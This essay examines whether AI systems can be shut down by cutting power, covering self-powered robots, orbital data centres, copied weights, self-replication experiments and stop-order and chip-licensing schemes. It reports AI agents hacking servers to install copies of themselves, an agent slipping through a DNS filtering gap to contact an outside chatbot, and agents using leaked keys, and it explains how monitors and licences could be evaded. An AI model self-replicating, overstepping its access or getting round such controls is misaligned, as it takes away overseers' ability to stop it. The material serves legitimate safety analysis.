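A robot that draws 500 watts from a 2-kilowatt-hour battery runs for 2,000 ÷ 500, or four hours, which matches the figure for Atlas. Solar panels that convert a fifth of the light, in a place where sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre counting nights and cloudy days, deliver an average of roughly 40 watts per square metre. To run continuously on these panels, the robot would need 500 ÷ 40, or 12.5 square metres, about the size of a parking space, before any losses in the battery.

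A humanoid can't carry that much. It might fit half a square metre on its back and shoulders, which would collect 20 watts. By the formula above, its running time would rise from four hours to 2,000 ÷ 480, or four hours and ten minutes. If it switched itself off to charge, it would collect 480 watt-hours in a whole day, enough for just under an hour of work. It would do better to leave a large array in a field and keep returning to it, but people could then wait for it there.

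An AI server that draws 10 kilowatts needs 250 square metres of solar panels, slightly less than the area of a tennis court. It also needs 140 kilowatt-hours of battery capacity to run through a 14-hour night, 70 times what the robot carries. One of the 140-kilowatt racks at Microsoft's Atlanta site would need 3,500 square metres of panels, and a 100-megawatt data centre would need 2.5 square kilometres.

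This gives the critics some support. A determined owner could run a server from solar panels on the roof of a large barn, and no utility would be able to switch it off. But anyone on site could still cut the cable between the panels and the server. Defenders of the off-switch can also point out that the machines that run the largest models need too much power to be mobile.

A robot can carry the computer and battery needed to run a smaller model. UBTech says its Walker S3 robot has 2,070 TOPS (trillions of operations per second) of onboard computing, five to six times as much as its predecessor. Nvidia quotes the same figure for Jetson Thor, a robot computer that has 128 gigabytes of memory and draws at most 130 watts. At half a byte per weight, that memory could hold at most about 250 billion weights, which is enough for a substantial model but not for one with a trillion weights. A 2-kilowatt-hour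 battery could power the computer alone for about 15 hours.

### Computing in orbit

In space, large models may be able to run without mains power. Solar panels in the right orbit can be up to eight times as productive as panels on Earth and produce power almost continuously, according to PPC Land's *Google targets 2027 for space-based AI computing prototype launch*. At 320 watts per square metre, eight times the 40 watts on Earth, the 10-kilowatt server would need about 31 square metres of panel instead of 250, and a much smaller battery.

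On 1 October 2026 Google launched a refrigerator-sized satellite carrying four of its AI chips. The satellite is the most advanced test of Google's plan, runs on solar power and will carry out experiments for about a year. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure* that cooling is harder in space because fans and water don't work well there. The satellite gets rid of heat through pipes and radiators. It has more than enough sunlight, but Google runs the chips for only 15 minutes at a time before switching them off to cool.

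The planned satellites are much bigger. SpaceX's AI1 would have 150 kilowatts of power, though the economics are unproven, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026). At 320 watts per square metre, it would need about 470 square metres of solar panels. Nvidia and SpaceX want to launch a solar-powered system with 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors in 2027, according to Udinmwen's *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth* (2026). SpaceX has applied to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, and Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin has proposed 51,600.

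Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said in January 2026 that space would be the cheapest place for AI within three years. Quiroz-Gutierrez lists reasons for doubt, including the weight of the solar arrays, the cost of launching them and the errors that radiation causes in chips. As of December 2026, orbital computing is limited to small tests, though there are plans for very large systems.

If the plans succeed, nobody on the ground will be able to cut the power. An operator can order a satellite to shut down its chips, but this works only if the satellite carries out the command. In April 2010 a simple fault caused Galaxy 15, a communications satellite with no AI on board, to stop responding to its owner, Intelsat. It drifted along its orbit with its transmitter still on. Intelsat kept sending commands and waited for the satellite to lose its orientation, so that its panels would turn away from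 the Sun. More than eight months passed before the batteries ran down in late December, the electronics reset and the satellite began to accept commands again.

People could still cut an orbital data centre off from its users. Its answers have to come down by radio or laser, and a model that can't communicate with anyone on Earth can't do much harm there. But closing one ground station may not be enough. Google (2025) describes an interconnected network of satellites, in which one that lost its link to the ground might be able to send its data through a neighbour.

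### Robots that depend on a distant model

A robot on Earth that has its own battery may also depend on a data link if a large model in a data centre makes its decisions. When people stop the model or block the link, the robot still has power, but only its local software can control it.

Even a weak dependence on remote staff can halt machines that carry their own power, as happened to some of Waymo's driverless cars in December 2025. A blackout in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. The cars have their own batteries and onboard computers, so they still had power, and Waymo had designed them to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. But some of them sent requests to remote staff to confirm what to do, the requests piled up, and cars stood at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo suspended the service.

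Blocking a robot's link to a dangerous model would stop the model from controlling that robot, but the model would keep running in its data centre and might find another robot to control. Somebody would have to shut it down there as well. The Atlas robot can work on its own or under remote control, so its owner would need to know which mode it was in before deciding what to cut.

### What an emergency stop does

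Factories have long had to stop dangerous machines quickly. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. The categories differ in what happens to the power to the actuators, the motors and other parts that move the machine.

| Stop category | Power to the actuators | What a humanoid would do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off at once | Collapse |
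| 1 | Stays on until the machine has come to a controlled stop, then goes off | Kneel or sit, then go limp |
| 2 | Stays on after a controlled stop | Stand still, balancing |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1. A companion standard, ISO 13850, requires that the stop override the machine's other operations and that resetting the button alone not restart the machine. Ernest Davis wants to seal a device inside a robot to cut its power on a signal, which would amount to a category 0 stop.

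None of the three stop categories requires anyone to switch off the computer. After a category 0 stop, a robot can't move its arms, but its processor and radio may still be working. This is usually convenient, because the controller can record what went wrong. An emergency stop is enough if the danger is that the robot will hit someone, but it may not help at all if the danger is what an AI system might send over a network.

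### When cutting the power is dangerous

A humanoid robot stays upright because its motors keep correcting its balance, so cutting its power could make it fall, and the person who pressed the emergency button may be standing next to it. Walker S3 is 1.74 metres tall and weighs 59.3 kilograms. If its centre of mass fell by 0.8 metres, the fall would release about 465 joules (59.3 × 9.8 × 0.8), as much energy as a 10-kilogram weight dropped from nearly five metres.

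A category 1 stop would let the robot sit down before its power is cut. But sitting down requires working motors, sensors and software, and a fault in one of these may have caused the emergency. A category 2 stop avoids the fall but leaves a possibly faulty robot standing with its motors live, and the standards do not allow it as an emergency stop.

The main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, had a major revision in 2025, but it was not written for machines that balance. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has been preparing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots "with actively controlled stability", whether they balance on legs or on wheels. It was still a draft in 2025. It will have to address the risk that the quickest way of cutting power to these robots can make them fall on someone.

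At 110 kilometres an hour, a driverless car that lost all power would travel about 31 metres every second with nothing steering it. Engineers therefore aim for a stable stop that makes a crash less likely, which the industry standard SAE J3016 calls a minimal risk condition. Which stop is safest depends on the situation. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from the company Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. It would have been much safer for her if the robotaxi had stayed where it was, but a car that stays stopped in the fast lane of a motorway could cause a pile-up.

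An aircraft has no safe state until it lands. When an Air Transat airliner ran out of fuel over the Atlantic in 2001, the crew glided it for about 19 minutes to an airfield in the Azores, and everyone on board survived. A small turbine, driven by the air rushing past, powered essential controls, and without it the crew would have had far less chance of landing safely. A small drone with four rotors can't glide, so it falls when its motors stop.

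In these cases, people need a way to switch off the AI while leaving the machine enough power to land, park or sit down. Engineers could add a simple, separate controller that takes over when the AI stops and cuts the remaining power once the machine is at rest. The AI must not be able to alter this controller. The controller also adds cost and weight, and it can fail like any other part.

### Parts and repair

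Self-powered machines still wear out. The swap stations for Walker S2 monitor its batteries, and a technician can replace one that starts to degrade, according to CyberGuy's *Humanoid robot swaps its own battery to work 24/7*. Computers need repairs too. Meta reported that faulty GPUs caused 148 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs. At that rate, a system with 72 GPUs would have four or five such faults a year. A restart clears some of them, but nobody can replace a permanently failed chip in orbit.

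People could stop a self-powered machine by refusing to maintain it, but this would be slow. Suppose that each month a tenth of the working robots in a fleet develop a fault that only people can repair. If people stopped repairing them, half the fleet would still be working after six and a half months, and 28 per cent after a year. The fleet would last longer if the robots had spare parts or could strip the broken machines. Withholding repairs could therefore decide a dispute that lasted for years, but would be of little use in an emergency of a few days.

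The refusal would also have to be widespread, because an owner who wanted the robots to keep working could pay someone to repair them. Rosenfeld hopes that an AI would hesitate to eliminate the people who reset its breakers, and the same reasoning applies to the people who make its spare parts. But an AI that needs people alive and working doesn't necessarily have to obey them, because it could pay, deceive or threaten them instead.

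This leverage will probably shrink as robots take over more of the work. According to the news site The Decoder, anyone servicing an Atlas can replace any of its limbs in under five minutes. Boston Dynamics presumably wants to save its customers time, but another robot might also learn to do such a quick repair. The site also reports that Robert Playter, then the company's chief executive, thought it could be years before robots replaced human workers, and that people would still be needed even then.

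Chips are much harder to replace, since making them takes specialised factories and suppliers in many countries. MERICS reports that Texas Instruments has bought UBTech's Walker S2 robots for its semiconductor plants, and that UBTech uses Texas Instruments components in its robots. People still run those plants, and having a few robots move materials is far from running a factory without people. For now, a fleet of robots that lost human help could perhaps find its own electricity, but it could not make its own chips.

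## Copies of a model on other people's computers

A robot has to carry or find its own energy, but if someone copies a model's weights to a second computer and runs them there, the owner of that computer pays for the electricity and repairs. Every copy may be tethered, but cutting the power to one computer stops only the copy running on it. To stop the model altogether, people have to find every computer that runs it and persuade or force whoever controls the power to switch it off. So premise 1 of the argument for cutting the power can be true of every computer involved while premise 3, that the system runs nowhere else, is false.

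### What a copy costs

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file. It fits on a portable drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer it in about two and a quarter hours.

Running the model takes much more hardware than storing it, because the chips need the weights in their own fast memory. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 gigabytes, so 1,000 gigabytes of weights fill 12.5 of them. That means at least 13 GPUs, plus some spare memory for the work in progress. These GPUs usually come in servers of eight that draw about 10 kilowatts each. One copy therefore needs two servers and 20 kilowatts, roughly the average consumption of 16 American homes.

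Renting two H100s costs $5 to $8 an hour, according to Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. At that price, and at one byte per weight, the costs look like this:

| Weights in the model | Size of the file | 80-gigabyte chips needed to hold it | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 27 gigabytes | 1 | $2.50 to $4 |
| 122 billion | 122 gigabytes | 2 | $5 to $8 |
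| 1 trillion | 1 terabyte | 13 | $33 to $52 |
| 5 trillion | 5 terabytes | 63 | $158 to $252 |

The bottom row is there because some of the strongest models may have more than 5 trillion weights, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. Storing each weight in half a byte would roughly halve the figures for the larger models, usually with some loss of quality.

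Running copies of a model therefore costs far more than storing them. A thousand copies of the trillion-weight model would need a thousand drives, which would fit in a cupboard. Running them all at once would take at least 13,000 GPUs and about 20 megawatts, and renting the GPUs for a year would cost between $285 million and $456 million at the rates above. Somebody has to own those chips and pay for the electricity, and each of those people can cut the power.

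### Copies that people make

People made most copies of AI models on purpose. A developer's backups and duplicate sites complicate a shutdown, but the developer knows where they are and can tell its own staff to turn them off.

A developer that releases a model's weights openly gives up control over where the model runs. Anyone can download the weights, and the developer has no list of the computers that run them. It can ask download sites to remove the weights, but this doesn't affect copies that people already have. Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded a model that turns out to be dangerous, and 99 per cent of them delete it when asked. A hundred copies would remain, and any of their owners could put the weights back online.

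The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that developers can't patch weaknesses in open-weight models because they no longer host them. Users can also cheaply remove a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, and disable any separate software that monitors it. If a developer had trained a model to accept shutdown, a user could probably remove that training too.

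This does not make today's open models an emergency. People run them on their own machines and switch them off when they have finished. The difficulty arises only if a model turns out to be dangerous after its release, because by then no one can shut down all the copies.

Someone who steals a copy of a model wants to keep it. A company that monitors its outgoing traffic might notice a terabyte of weights leaving its network, but a thief could send the data slowly, or an employee could carry it out on a drive. Once a hostile government has the weights in its own data centre, the developer cannot cut the power there.

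If a model copied itself onto a computer it had broken into, that copy would in one respect be easier to deal with than a stolen one. The computer's owner would presumably switch the copy off once they knew about it. The obstacle would therefore be finding the copy, rather than getting its holder to cooperate, as with a stolen one.

### Whether a model can copy itself

Researchers use the term self-replication for an AI agent setting up a complete working copy of itself on another machine without human supervision. To do this, the agent needs a machine it can use, and it must copy over its weights, the software that runs them, and the program that lets the model act as an agent (the harness).

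AISI's RepliBench benchmark separately tests the steps a model would need to copy itself onto other computers. Its tasks cover obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy, and keeping access to the machine. On 11 of its 20 evaluations, AISI found that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They did best at the early stages, such as getting money and computing power, and struggled to install copies and keep them in place.

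In another RepliBench result, Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. This is weaker than it sounds, because a task counts as passed if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7 per cent of the time will reach 50 per cent. A real agent might get ten attempts at some steps, but a failed break-in could alert somebody.

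An agent is also less likely to complete the whole job than any single step. If it had a 60 per cent chance of completing each of four steps, it would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time (0.6⁴). AISI calls its tasks simplified versions of the real actions, and judged in 2025 that models were unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory.

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan and colleagues gave each system ten trials at copying itself. Nine systems managed at least one complete replication, and the best two each succeeded in seven trials. The success rate rose with the general ability of the underlying model. The agents already had access to the machine they were copying themselves to, so the experiment didn't test whether they could break into one.

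In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on AI risks, still described the gap between such demonstrations and robust persistence as large. One of its examples was that models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. An agent would avoid these checks if it broke into somebody else's server, and three months after the report, Air and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research published tests of this kind of break-in.

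The researchers put an agent on one machine and told it to break into a second, deliberately vulnerable machine and set up a working copy of a model there. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests. The percentages below leave out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Agent | Released | What it copied | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Another model's weights | 6% |
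| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Another model's weights | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Another model's weights | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Another model's weights | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Another model's weights | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open weights | Its own weights | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open weights | Its own weights | 33% |

The third column matters because not every model copied itself. The Qwen models did, but the Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers and had no access to their own weights, so the researchers gave them the 122-billion-weight Qwen model to copy instead. The 81 per cent is therefore evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could install a model on a hacked server, but not that it could have got its own weights out of Anthropic, which would be a different and probably much harder job.

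In a further test, the researchers gave a single prompt to Qwen3.6-27B running on a machine in Canada. The model broke into a server in the United States and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same on a server in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same on a server in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help, and the researchers ended it while the last copy was still working.

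If each copy took about an hour to make another, the population would pass a million within a day. In practice, it would run out of suitable computers long before then. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck is likely to be finding servers that have the right chips, are reachable from the internet and are weak enough to break into. They told the agents which machine to attack, so they didn't test this. Each target also had a single simple flaw and none of the layered defences that a company would normally have. Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive cybersecurity quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and thought the outcome would look far less frightening on a company network with even moderate monitoring.

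O'Reilly's criticism is a good reason not to read 33 per cent as the chance of success on the real internet. It is less reassuring about the overall risk, because Claude's success rate on the same easy target rose from 6 to 81 per cent in nine months, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. By the end of July 2026, OpenAI's agents had also compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which were not an easy target set up by a researcher.

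All these agents were following instructions to replicate. According to Air and colleagues, AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, but another group found that over half the models it tested tried to replicate when put under operational pressure and given access to a cluster of computers. A person could also tell a model to spread, and experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using AI agents than about models acting on their own.

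Two companies have meanwhile loosened their rules on autonomous replication. In 2026, Anthropic removed it from the list of abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards. OpenAI moved it into a research category, so it no longer holds up the release of a model.

### Televisions and ovens

Large models need data-centre chips, which limits where copies can be hidden, but small models can run on much less powerful hardware. Anthropic's researchers ran a 26-billion-weight Google model by splitting it among 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, which they bought for about $55 each. Each box had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the whole model. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one), so a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes.

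In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), Zhou and Freeman also tested whether an AI-driven worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) could spread. They placed it on one of eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. GLM-5.2, a large open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but couldn't combine them. The researchers expect small models to match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

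GLM-5.2 was not copying itself either. The model it installed on the eight machines had only 8 billion weights, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), from the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻. To keep spreading unaided, a worm needs a single model that is capable enough to do the spreading and small enough to run on the machines it finds. Nobody had demonstrated such a model when the study came out in October.

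The software executive Gregory Kurtzer, whom Nolan quotes, called the experiment "engineered to succeed". He is right that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the researchers instructed them to spread, and that the target machines required no login. He is also right that the test doesn't establish the forecast. But cheap devices often have very weak security. A criminal network called Kimwolf took over more than two million of them, mostly off-brand TV boxes, without help from a language model.

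If an AI worm did the same, cutting the power would be nearly useless as a general remedy. Owners would have no reason to suspect their TV boxes and unplug them, and unplugging one would leave the other copies running. Zhou and Freeman stress that there would be no central point to shut off.

The worm would also be slow and weak. If each copy needed 15 boxes, two million could run about 133,000 copies, but their combined computing power would equal only about 40 H100 chips, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*. That is about three times the 13 chips needed to hold a single trillion-weight model. If the number of infected devices doubled every three days, it would take 51 days (17 doublings) to grow from 15 to two million. Meanwhile, the devices would be sending large files to devices they don't normally communicate with.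 Internet providers could detect this traffic and quarantine the customers it came from, which would be easier than asking two million households to check their devices.

### Vermeer's three global responses

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Vermeer, the RAND scientist who calls a local cut-off trivial, also examines what a government could do if a far more capable system had already spread around the world. He assumes that the system threatens humanity or the survival of the US government and can function without human maintainers. He considers only measures with global reach that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice, so he leaves out cutting the power to data centres, which is a local measure.

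The most violent of the three is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. The United States would detonate nuclear warheads high above the ground, and the pulse would induce sudden high voltages in wires and circuits below. The field peaks at 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna and perhaps destroy the electronics attached to it.

A pulse of near-peak strength covers only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 detonations to cover the contiguous United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. Buildings also weaken the pulse. Metal siding without windows cuts the field to a tenth of its strength, and large computing facilities may be well shielded in this way. So the pulse might wreck electronics in hospitals and homes while sparing many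 of the chips it was meant to destroy.

Vermeer thinks a pulse might do more damage to the power grid, which would indirectly cut off the AI's electricity. But data centres with working generators would keep running after most people had lost power. Other nuclear states would also see warheads going off over their territory and might reasonably take this for the start of a war. He concludes that a pulse may not be viable, and that if authorities know the targets, they would do better to cut the power to a data-centre cluster or a region.

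A global internet shutdown would aim to stop the AI from spreading further and its copies from coordinating. Vermeer looks at three ways to do it:

- The large backbone networks could withdraw the routing information that tells other networks how to reach them. Most of these networks are probably outside the United States, and nearly all would have to act at once.
- The operators of the root servers, which sit at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, could switch them off. Nine of the 12 operators have their headquarters in the United States. But many computers keep local records of addresses, so most lookups would go on working for about a day, and an AI could use numerical addresses without looking them up.
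- People could physically disconnect the exchange points where networks meet and the undersea cables between continents. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. There are more than 1,000 exchanges in all, though, as well as private cables and satellite links.

Even a successful shutdown of the internet would only contain the AI, because every copy would still have power and could keep working on the machine it was on. People would have to track down the copies without the internet, and without whatever parts of banking, emergency services, traffic control and industry had stopped along with it. A capable AI might also find ways to communicate through systems it already controlled, while ordinary users would be cut off.

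Vermeer's third option is to send other AI systems after the rogue one. One type, which he calls digital vermin, would copy itself widely and use up computing power so that the rogue AI had less. The other, hunter/killer AI, would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Both types would have to break into computers worldwide, and both might damage those computers or escape control themselves. Vermeer would prefer the vermin to have a kill switch, but he treats this as optional, partly because the rogue AI might find the switch and use it.

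The hunters involve a similar conflict. If people restrict them tightly enough to stay in control, the hunters may lose to a rogue AI with no such restrictions. However, governments could give the hunters whole data centres, which would be a large advantage over a rogue AI that had to find machines wherever it could. Vermeer thinks such tools are somewhat more likely to work than the other two options, but they are highly speculative.

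He suggests that governments might use the measures in layers, and he thinks that planning with other countries beforehand would make better ones possible, such as quick local and national action in many places at once. He mainly concludes that people should prevent such a crisis, since they may have no effective way to end one. His argument is persuasive for the case he describes, in which the AI is already worldwide and can do without people. No present system comes close to meeting the second condition.

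### Finding copies one at a time

Defenders of the off-switch can reasonably reply that a stray copy needs hardware, electricity and usually money, and has to hide while it gets them. If it rents computers, it needs a means of payment and an account, which the cloud company can close. If it steals computing power, the owner may notice that chips bought for another purpose are busy, especially since each may cost several dollars an hour. People could then find the copies and cut them off one at a time, as they already do with ordinary malicious software, so a global switch would be unnecessary.

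Whether this works depends on speed. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) gives the condition for a population of copies to persist as

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

where the two terms are the rates at which new copies appear and existing ones disappear. Suppose each running copy makes another every three days on average, and defenders find and stop each one after an average of ten days. The population grows by 1/3 − 1/10, or 0.23 per copy per day, and doubles about every three days. If defenders cut the average to two days, the rate becomes 1/3 − 1/2, or −0.17. Ten thousand copies would then dwindle to about one in eight weeks, and nobody would need to stop them all on the same day.

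Companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to figures that Air and colleagues cite. They doubt that defenders could keep up with copies that take less than an hour to make. Defenders could in principle see the copies' large file transfers and heavy use of chips, but these resemble the normal work of any company that runs AI models. But copying at that speed depends on a supply of vulnerable, well-equipped servers. As the copies used these up and owners repaired the flaws, new copies would become harder to make.

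A trillion-weight model on stolen hardware needs two servers of a kind that few organisations own, and most of those organisations monitor them. Small models can run on far more computers, which makes copies harder to find, but each copy can do less harm. The argument that copies can be found and switched off is therefore strongest for the largest models, which are the ones people would most want to stop. It will weaken if small models become as capable as today's large ones, or if the necessary chips become common.

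Cutting the power to every copy also requires somebody with the job of finding the copies and the authority to stop them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, warns that once copies have spread across many organisations, no party can enforce a shutdown on all of them. A cloud company can close accounts on its own service, and police can seize servers in their own country, but neither can do much about a copy that someone in another country willingly runs on their own computer.

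Copies that aren't running are even harder to find, because a file on a disk uses no electricity, needs no rented chips and sends no network traffic. After stopping the last running copy, people would still have to search for the files or watch for another copy to start running.

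## Stop orders and chips that need regular permission to run

Besides electricity, a running copy of a model needs chips, a network connection to affect anything beyond its own computer, and often an account with the company that runs it. People can withhold any of these while leaving the power on.

Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, in *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 briefing from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, place shutdown at several levels. These run from hardware and buildings up to the software and communications that let an AI system act. Each level has an "intervention owner", meaning whoever has the technical means to carry out a stop, and this may be neither the model's developer nor the owner of the equipment. Five levels cover most cases:

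| Level | Who usually controls it | Narrow action | Broad action | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | The data centre's operator | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect every chip working on a job | Copies on other chips |
| Site | The operator or the utility | Cut the power to one rack | Cut the power to the whole building | Copies at other sites |
| Network | The site's network staff or an internet provider | Block one address | Disconnect the site from the internet | The model itself, which can still compute |
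| Model service | The company that runs the model | Refuse one job | Stop serving the model to everyone | Copies held elsewhere, and programs an agent has already started |
| Account | The company that runs the service, or its customer | End one session | Suspend a whole company's account | The model, for every other customer |

Broader actions cause more disruption, so the right level depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, closing an account or blocking an address may be enough. Feldgoise and colleagues think that an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require organisations to coordinate several broad actions at once. Before giving an order, somebody has to know where the incident comes from, which action would stop it with the least disruption, and whom to call. Somebody also has to check that the order worked, since an agent that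 appears to have stopped may have moved to another machine.

Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School, whom Hall interviewed, thinks companies have to decide in advance how they will respond. He says those without the right policies "have no prayer".

Stopping an agent at the account level can be very precise. Axios reports that MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells Agent Kill Switch, which can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account. It also blocks the credentials (passwords and digital keys) that the agent needs. Salesforce says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That is plausible for the credentials the product manages, but an agent may find others. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents used developer keys they found online to access US Census Bureau data, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*.

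### From the order to the last output

An agent works by asking a model what to do, doing it, and asking again. So one way to stop it is to refuse its next request. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system of this kind, which the company announced in November 2026 for the computers it uses for research. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the sequence:

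1. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on how serious a problem looks, it alerts staff or pauses the job.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room, which marks the job as ended.
3. The job asks for more output. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks whether the job still has permission.
4. The engine refuses, and the job gets nothing more from the model.

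Output can continue for up to 35 seconds after a stop order. The system briefly stores recent permission checks, so a job may keep getting output until its stored permission runs out. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes Control Room as one of several defences. Training runs have no internet access, and teams of the company's strongest models keep trying to break out so that staff can find the gaps. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the stop happens in the inference system, so it works even if a researcher forgot to put a stop function in their own program. This is an advantage because a badly written program can ignore a request to quit, but it can't produce the model's output by itself.

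A large group of agents can do a lot in thirty-five seconds. OpenAI has set 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. If each agent in a group that size produced 50 tokens a second, they would produce 17.5 million tokens before the last one stopped, about as much text as 130 novels. A program that an agent had already started could keep running even after that, because it no longer needs the model. Staff would have to find and stop such programs separately.

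If Control Room breaks down, somebody switches it off or the system detects tampering, the inference engine also refuses every request that depends on it until the service returns. An AI therefore gains nothing by crashing it. This safeguard doesn't protect against a subtler attack that leaves Control Room working but makes it approve a job it should have stopped.

The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to other research. OpenAI says its public services are more centralised and have their own arrangements for taking a model down.

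### The stop that took two and a half hours

On 20 September 2026, before OpenAI announced Control Room, one of its agents was working on a training task that involved searching for information. The agent found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, and used it to send a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the run didn't shut down automatically, and it went on for about two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

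If the person had ordered a stop that takes 35 seconds as soon as they acknowledged the alert, the run would have ended within 19 minutes of the agent's first message. Nearly all of that time would have been spent noticing the problem, since the 35 seconds are counted only from when a person or software decides to intervene.

Monitoring may also miss the problem altogether, in which case a fast stop is useless. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. Half of the attacks went undetected in all ten trials, and only eight were caught every time. Anthropic had designed these attacks specially, so the results don't give the detection rate for ordinary misbehaviour.

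OpenAI then stopped much more than one job. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools. It investigated the cause and added blocks in two independent layers. TechSpot reports that OpenAI planned a fresh training run instead of resuming training of the model involved.

OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and said it expected to have to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). On 23 October OpenAI said it had resumed training its most advanced models with tighter security and no internet access (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*).

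This is good evidence that a company can stop its most important work for 11 days without cutting the power. It is weaker evidence that a company could do the same with a hostile system, since no report suggests the model tried to prevent the pause.

During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) also proposed that developers should have to document a run's safety before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and feedback. Under such a rule, a run would stop by default unless somebody had made the case for continuing. OpenAI has a similar rule for alerts, under which staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes.

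### Permission that expires

Engineers can design a chip to stop running unless it keeps receiving a message, called a keep-alive signal. Many trains have a mechanical version, a handle or pedal that the driver has to keep pressing. If the driver collapses, the brakes come on.

Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that every data-centre chip could need a message from "the authorities" once a minute. Without it, the chip would not operate. A safe version would have to work roughly like this:

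1. The authority holds a secret key for signing messages. Each chip holds a matching public key, which can check a signature but can't create one.
2. The chip generates a random number and sends it to the authority with its own serial number.
3. If the authority wants the chip to continue, it signs a licence containing both numbers and a time limit.
4. The chip checks the signature and both numbers, then restarts a countdown in its own circuits.
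5. If the countdown reaches zero before another valid licence arrives, the chip refuses further work.

The random number stops the owner from reusing an old licence, and the serial number stops one chip from using another's. The countdown has to be inside the chip, because otherwise the owner, or an AI that controlled the server, could set the clock back.

The idea of chips that need permission to run predates the current interest in kill switches. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would need an "operating license". Axios reports that versions of this technology already exist, but that the think tank thought they needed stronger protection against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

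James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a related scheme called offline licensing, in which a chip works only if it has an unused licence from a regulator. If a licence permits a fixed amount of computing instead of a fixed time, the chip needs neither a reliable clock nor a constant connection, and somebody could deliver the licence on a memory stick. But the owner, or an AI, could then save up the permitted computing. A licence for 30 days at full speed would last 300 days at a tenth of that speed.

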